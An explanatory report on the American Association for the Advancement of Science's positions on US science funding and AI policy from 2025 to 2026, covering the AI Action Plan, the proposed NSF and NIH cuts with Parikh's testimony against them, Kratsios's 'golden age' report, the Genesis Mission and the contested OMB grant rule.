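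The research groups that published their answers mostly asked for stable funding and simpler rules. The American Council on Education and other higher education associations wrote that delays in distributing federal money had led some researchers to move their work abroad, including to China. Many university groups also opposed Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's proposal to tax universities' patent revenue. Most groups that discussed AI were cautiously hopeful about it. COGR, an association of research institutions, wanted funding agencies to agree on standards for using AI in grant proposals and research. In *Accelerating the American Scientific Enterprise* (2025), the presidents of the three National Academies welcomed OSTP's effort.

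VAST addressed many of the same topics and could have served as a response, but no AAAS response has surfaced. There is also no good evidence that other groups used VAST as a template. The National Alliance for Eye and Vision Research gave its supporters a draft response that stressed the integrity of peer review and predictable funding for projects that researchers propose themselves. VAST's national priority-setting might move money away from such projects and toward fields that the government chooses.

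OSTP's director, Michael Kratsios, published his own recommendations for federal science in July 2026, including more money for AI, as Eos reported.

### AI risk and regulation

AAAS does not appear to have published a position on whether the government should require safety tests for AI models, license their developers or hold them liable for harm. Its public statements mostly treat AI as a field to fund or a tool for research, and it has done no more about AI risk than host people who discuss it.

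AAAS devoted its annual Forum on Science and Technology Policy on July 12, 2024 entirely to AI. According to Knowledgespeak's *AAAS Policy Forum highlights AI breakthroughs, challenges, and calls to action*, speakers warned that people could use AI to develop chemical weapons or spread disinformation on a huge scale. Fay Cobb Payton, an emerita professor at North Carolina State University, worried that reliance on AI would erode people's thinking and computing skills. Elham Tabassi, then chief AI adviser at NIST, wanted measurable standards for trustworthy AI and systems that make it "easy to recover" when something goes wrong.

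Executives at Microsoft and IBM gave the opening and closing lectures. Microsoft's Eric Horvitz said AI had cut a search for new battery materials from an estimated 20 years and $2 billion to 80 hours and $350,000. George Washington University's *Event Recap*, by a student who attended, describes that work more modestly, as identifying candidate materials. Those candidates would still have to be developed into working batteries. The student also reported a discussion of whether poorer countries would have access to AI, and doubted that private companies should lead the most advanced research.

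Parikh encouraged the audience to help shape AI, telling them, "You can build the future." The forum ended with a call for government, universities and industry to work together on responsible development. Few would dispute that goal, but the call included no specific requirements for any of them. AAAS showed that it takes the risks seriously through its choice of theme and speakers, but it did not adopt Tabassi's standards or anyone else's proposals as policy.

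AAAS's 2026 annual meeting in Phoenix also included a panel on AI's impact on society, with Tabassi among the speakers. The Computing Community Consortium (2026) organized the panel, so it is even weaker evidence of AAAS's own position.

Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2025) made a more developed argument about regulation in *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*, published in *Science* that July. They argued that policy should both follow scientific evidence and help produce more of it, and suggested that when experts disagree about a risk, policymakers can look for ways to get evidence faster. Nelson and several Stanford researchers were co-authors, and Stanford's Action Plan filing also recommended evidence-based policy. Parikh may well agree, but the article represents only its authors' views.

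### What the AI Action Plan adopted

The White House published the AI Action Plan in July 2025, with recommendations on innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. For scientists, it recommended investing in automated laboratories, better scientific datasets and basic AI research, and continuing NAIRR. These recommendations overlap with VAST's call for AI investment, but also with what AAU and the computing societies wanted. The plan provided no money, and the White House was seeking deep cuts at NSF at the time.

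The plan also encouraged open-source and open-weight AI models, which anyone can download and run. Stanford had put open innovation first among its four recommendations, but the request drew more than 10,000 responses, so no single one can confidently be credited with this policy.

The administration largely took the approach to regulation that its original question had implied. The plan directed agencies to identify and remove rules that hinder AI, and it recommended the request for comment that OSTP issued that September. It also directed agencies that fund AI projects to consider whether a state's AI laws might make the money less effective. But it included some work on safety: research on how AI models work and how to control them, and government evaluations of the most advanced models for national security risks.

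## The federal science cuts of 2025 and their aftermath

AAAS opposed the Trump administration's science cuts from the start, and Congress rejected most of the cuts that needed its approval. Actions the executive branch could take on its own, such as canceling grants and delaying funds, were harder to stop. The administration meanwhile promised to protect AI research, so AAAS's case came to depend partly on whether AI can thrive while the rest of science shrinks.

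### From the spending freeze to Boston

In late January 2025, the administration announced an abrupt freeze on federal science funding. Parikh testified to the House Science Committee on February 5.

Parikh started with the system that developed after World War II, in which the government paid for fundamental research, mostly at universities and national laboratories, and companies turned the discoveries into products. Private investment has since far outgrown federal spending, but Parikh argued that it cannot replace federal money, which pays for the "seed corn" of later advances. He then discussed the freeze's effect on early-career scientists, many of whom live from paycheck to paycheck. Some had told him they were thinking of leaving research. The country can therefore lose scientists permanently even if the interruption is short. He also warned that China was watching. It already trained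 more scientists and engineers than the United States, filed more international patents and published as many highly cited papers.

The evidence for these steps is uneven. Parikh cited the National Science Board's published indicators to support his testimony, but he based his point about young scientists on conversations and did not estimate how many would leave.

He also conceded to the committee that many of the structures behind American science were "outdated", that obsolete regulations were holding researchers back, and that institutions need occasional disruption. But he objected to stopping funding without warning.

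Parikh was blunter at the AAAS annual meeting in Boston that month, where he told some 3,500 attendees that "destruction for the ill-conceived notion of cutting costs" had not put an American on the Moon. He called the next month one of the most important in the history of American science and technology because a temporary spending law was due to expire on March 14. He feared that Congress would write lower budgets into its replacement, as he explained in Science Friday's *Making Sense Of Federal Cuts To Science* (2025). For NSF, at least, Congress kept the budget flat.

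When asked in the same interview whether science could run more efficiently, Parikh answered "Absolutely", but he meant setting priorities rather than spending less. He said researchers spend almost half their time on administrative tasks, and agencies could start reducing that work by agreeing on one form for applicants' biographies. The administration's layoffs made no such improvements. He cited a new leader at a federal center for Alzheimer's research who lost the job because new hires are on probation and easy to dismiss.

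### Four dangers

On April 30, Parikh testified to the Senate Appropriations Committee about biomedical research. Parikh named four dangers:

- **Withheld money.** Agencies might never spend all of their 2025 funds. Over three months, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), NSF and others had slowed "dramatically" in committing money, because the process for reviewing proposals was nearly paralyzed. He gave no figure for the slowdown.
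- **Deep cuts in 2026.** Leaked documents suggested that the president would ask Congress to cut NIH by 20 to 44 percent. Cuts that large, he said, would cost the country its lead in biomedical research for a generation or more.
- **Haphazard reorganization.** Parikh did not oppose reorganizing NIH. He praised Senator Bill Cassidy's consultations on the subject and wanted Congress, researchers and patients involved.
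- **A 15 percent cap on indirect costs.** He opposed the cap while admitting that the existing system was "creaking from its own weight".

For example, a university that has negotiated a 50 percent rate can recover up to $50,000 for buildings and administration on a grant with $100,000 in direct research costs. Under the cap, it would recover $15,000 and have to find the other $35,000 elsewhere or do less research.

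Parikh also said that NSF had cut its graduate fellowships by more than half, and that Chinese companies were now involved in over 37 percent of larger drug licensing deals, up from zero as recently as 2019. The licensing figure is good evidence that China is a strong competitor, but it can't show that the 2025 cuts helped China, because most of the growth came before them.

Parikh chose his words and examples for a Republican Senate. He said that eliminating waste, fraud and abuse was a worthy goal but that the administration was pursuing it badly. The canceled projects he named included a health study in Alabama, Kentucky, Louisiana and Mississippi, all states with two Republican senators.

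### A budget request that spared AI

The president's request for fiscal 2026, released two days later on May 2, would have cut NSF's budget by more than half. The White House promised in a summary to maintain AI and quantum research "at key agencies". Victoria LaCivita, a White House science spokeswoman quoted in *The New York Times*, said the administration was moving money to priority areas and "ending woke science spending" (Zimmer, Broad and colleagues, 2025).

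Parikh told the *Times* that the consequences would be "catastrophic" if Congress agreed, and that the United States would have lost the global race for leadership in research. In the remarks the newspaper printed, he didn't address the exception for AI. He had mentioned AI once in his written testimony to the House, as a technology that shapes people's decisions "hundreds of times a day", and not at all in his written testimony for a Senate hearing on biomedical research.

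The following January, he made a version of the argument that protecting AI while cutting other science would eventually hurt AI.

### What Congress appropriated and agencies spent

Congress largely ignored the request. The table shows the results for NSF and for NIST, which develops measurement standards, including for AI. The figures come from Zimmer and colleagues and from the House Science Committee's hearing briefing, *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026). Zimmer and colleagues took the figure for NIST's 2026 request from AAAS.

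| Agency | 2025 enacted | 2026 request | 2026 enacted | 2027 request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSF | $9.06 billion | $3.9 billion | $8.75 billion | $3.96 billion |
| NIST | $1.16 billion | $0.83 billion | $1.85 billion | $0.85 billion |

Chemistry World reported that NIH's budget rose by just under 1 percent, although the White House had asked for a cut of roughly 40 percent.

In January 2026, when most of these numbers were known, Parikh said that funding looked "really promising" and that the United States was still in the race. In Science Friday's *One Year Into Trump's Term, Where Does Science Funding Stand?* (2026), he recalled warning that the country would drop out if Congress adopted the request. Congress didn't adopt it, so his prediction was never tested. He also remembered the proposed NIH cut as "over half", which slightly overstates the cut that Congress rejected.

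The spending law kept NSF's research funding flat, at about $7.18 billion, and cut its education funding by $234 million. Parikh said NSF's cut fell entirely on education, but Congress also took $93 million, about a fifth, from the account that pays for the agency's staff and operations. Those employees handle the grants, so this cut could worsen the delays that Parikh had complained about. NIST's budget rose, but its 2026 total includes $663 million for one-time projects that Congress specified. Without them, the budget would have been close to its 2025 level.

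Parikh distinguished the budget from what he called the "damage" of 2025, which more money would not undo. NSF awarded 2,000 graduate fellowships in 2024. It cut the number to 500 the next year because it was unsure what Congress would provide, then raised it to about 1,500. The final reduction was about a quarter, much less than Parikh had reported to the Senate, but students choosing a career before the increase could not have known the number would rise.

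He was gloomier at the AAAS annual meeting in Phoenix that February, where he said that "an entire generation of scientists has a scar". He called flat funding only a "runway" that gave researchers time to decide what came next, and said it was nothing to celebrate.

AAAS's president, Theresa Maldonado, presented preliminary figures at the same meeting. In 1980 the federal government paid for about 70 percent of the country's basic research and industry for under 15 percent. Now each pays for around 40 percent. She concluded that universities must rethink how they secure stable funding and their relationships with government and industry. Her figures complicate Parikh's claim that private money can't replace federal money, but they don't refute it. Industry now funds about as much basic research as the government does, but companies choose subjects that interest them and may leave others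 unfunded.

#### Money that did not go out

In January, Parikh worried mainly about whether agencies would spend their new budgets. By July, lawmakers were asking about nearly $1 billion in held-up NSF grants, about 11 percent of the agency's budget for the year. Michael Kratsios, the OSTP director, said he wasn't aware of the details and that NSF had to be "more deliberative" about what it funded (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*).

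Congress averted the deep cuts for 2026, one of the four dangers Parikh had named. Federal courts blocked the 15 percent caps on indirect costs at NIH and NSF in 2025, although the administration still wants to reduce those costs. The slow release of money has been the hardest of the four to fix.

### The case for a "new golden age"

Kratsios set out the administration's case most fully in July 2026 in *Science: A New Golden Age* (Kratsios, 2026), a report to the president. He mainly argued that the country has been spending more on research and getting less for it. He wrote that biomedical funding has grown enormously since the 1990s, yet major breakthroughs appear to have slowed and drug approvals have "flatlined".

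Kratsios blamed the way the government distributes research funding. Researchers spend nearly half their working hours on administration, some grants take almost two years to award, and review panels that decide by consensus tend to reject bold ideas. He proposed "golden tickets" that would let a single reviewer champion an unusual proposal, along with fast grants, prizes, long-term support for individual scientists, and funding for new kinds of research organizations. Companies now spend around $700 billion a year on research and development, more than triple what government and higher education spend together. He thought federal funding should adapt to this, but also wrote that it had "rightly grown" since 1945.

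The Foundation for American Innovation, a conservative think tank, had offered a blunter version in a December 2025 filing. *A Conservative Vision for an Accelerated, Flourishing Scientific Ecosystem* objected to treating science as "a slush fund for the salaries of college professors". It argued that researchers had once received money and independence in return for discoveries, and that this bargain with the public had broken down.

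Parikh would agree with much of Kratsios's diagnosis. He had complained about the same paperwork, and in his House testimony he called for testing new ways to fund research. But they disagree about how well science is doing. Six months before the report, Parikh dismissed as "baloney" the idea that science had made no progress since 1990, though Kratsios's claim is less extreme than that.

Even if Kratsios is right about the slowdown, his argument supports changing how agencies award grants much more than it supports halving NSF's budget. Eos pointed out that the report doesn't mention the administration's 2027 budget request. Agencies can hardly experiment with new grants if they have little money to award, though a defender of the cuts could reply that agencies rarely reform while their budgets are secure.

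The critics quoted in Eos doubted that the report was really about efficiency. Neal Lane, a former NSF director, expected the administration to use the report to justify further cuts. Keivan Stassun, an astrophysicist who served on NSF's governing board until Trump dismissed all its members in April 2026, said the plan would speed up commercial technology while "underinvesting in the fundamental research" behind it. Both spoke to reporters at *Science*, not on behalf of AAAS. No AAAS response to the report has turned up.

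#### New money for AI, from the same agencies

One of the report's priorities is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched in November 2025. The program, led by the Department of Energy, would connect federal supercomputers, laboratories and scientific data to AI systems. Kratsios told the House Science Committee on July 22, 2026 that agencies had committed more than $5 billion to it. Kovac reported that the money would come from NSF, NASA and other agencies, while federal research funding as a whole was set to decline in 2027. The first awards went to 278 projects involving 142 universities and 157 companies, according to AIP's *The Week of July 27, 2026* (2026).

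Parikh had called Genesis "a terrific idea" in January and added that such work "takes money". He said this before the administration gave the program a budget, so his praise doesn't mean he would support funding it at the expense of other research.

### Does AI depend on the rest of science?

Parikh argued that governments should fund research that looks odd or useless, because no one can tell which of it will matter. His best-known example is Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI. Parikh told Science Friday that Hinton worked on them for years "alone, in the wilderness", when it was easy to mock the work as a waste of money.

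That is a good argument against funding only today's priorities. It is a weaker argument for American research spending, because Hinton did much of this work in Canada and American companies still profited from it. The Federation of American Scientists made the historical claim more directly in its comment on a 2026 grant rule, counting "the foundations of modern AI" among the returns on federal research (FAS, 2026).

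But AI may need public money less now that large companies have their own commercial reasons to invest in it. Cuts to federal geology grants, for example, seem unlikely to slow the development of these companies' next models.

The argument is stronger for university research. NSF is the largest federal funder of university research in both mathematics and computer science, where many AI researchers train. Under the 2027 request, NSF expected to fund 7 percent of the proposals it received, down from 18 percent. Its AI spending would also fall to $655 million, below the 2025 level, according to the House Science Committee. The administration did request $17 million more for AI at NIST, almost all of it for a center that evaluates the capabilities and security risks of AI models.

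AI for science also depends on research in other fields. Genesis is supposed to use data that federal agencies have gathered across many fields, and someone has to keep producing such data. Kratsios himself wrote that however fast AI finds answers, people will still have to build the instruments and prototypes. If so, cutting experimental research would leave the new AI tools with less data to learn from and fewer ways to test their predictions.

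Broad cuts would therefore probably hurt academic AI research and the use of AI in other sciences long before they hurt the leading companies' models. This supports Parikh's case for broad funding, but it doesn't show that the United States would quickly lose its lead in AI.

### The grant rule and the 2027 budget

In May 2026, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) proposed a rule that would cover all federal grants, not only those for science. Political appointees would have to review each discretionary award before an agency could issue it. They would use "their independent judgment", and peer reviewers' recommendations would "remain advisory", according to Physics Today's *White House seeks broad authority over federal grants* (2026). Agencies could also cancel existing grants that no longer matched their priorities or the national interest.

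An OMB spokesperson said the changes would promote transparency and help agencies find waste, fraud and abuse (Insight Into Academia, *Trump Administration Proposes Sweeping Political Oversight of Federal Science Grants*). Kratsios defended them by telling the House that fewer grants were aiming for groundbreaking ideas, but it isn't clear why political appointees would choose bolder projects than scientists do. The American Council on Education, a university association, warned that a later Democratic administration would inherit the same power, and that researchers would suffer a "whiplash effect" as priorities changed (McKenzie, 2026, *White House Plan to Take Over Federal Grantmaking Draws Criticism*).

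AAAS opposed the rule, though Ellickson does not specify whether it posted a formal comment, a guide or a blog post. AAAS also has a stake in the rule because it publishes journals and runs a large annual meeting, and the rule would restrict the use of grants for publishing costs and conferences.

Holden Thorp, editor in chief of the *Science* journals, went further in an editorial, urging scientists to "flood OMB with responses" and telling universities and associations to prepare lawsuits. The editorial is not evidence that AAAS plans to sue.

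Congress paused the rule through a stopgap spending law. Kovac (2026) reported in *House passes stopgap bill that pauses changes to federal science grant-making process* that the House passed it by 370 to 48 on September 1. Trump signed it the next day. The law funds agencies at 2026 rates until December 11 and generally bars them from starting new programs, according to Nonprofit Brief's *What the Continuing Resolution Means for Your Federal Grants* (2026). Some agencies have nonetheless begun writing parts of the rule, including political review of awards, into their own policies. Ngun (2026) wrote in *Protecting Research in the Final Stretch of 2026* that NSF has scaled back some of its changes.

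Budgets for fiscal 2027 are also unsettled. The White House again asked Congress to cut NSF's budget by more than half and NASA's science budget by 42 percent. A House proposal would make much smaller cuts. No AAAS response to the 2027 request was found, but AAAS has probably made one, since it tracks these requests closely and fought a nearly identical one the year before.

In early December 2026, Congress had still not agreed on full-year spending, and none of the proposed funding bills would extend the block on the grant rule, according to the campaign page *Urge Congress to Block the OMB Rule and Support Science*. The American Institute of Biological Sciences was asking scientists to write to their representatives about the block (*Ask Congress to Extend the Block on the Proposed OMB Grants Rule*, 2026). Democrats, who have broadly opposed the rule, won both houses of Congress in November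 but do not take control until January. If the block lapses on December 11, OMB will be free to finalize the rule before the new Congress begins.
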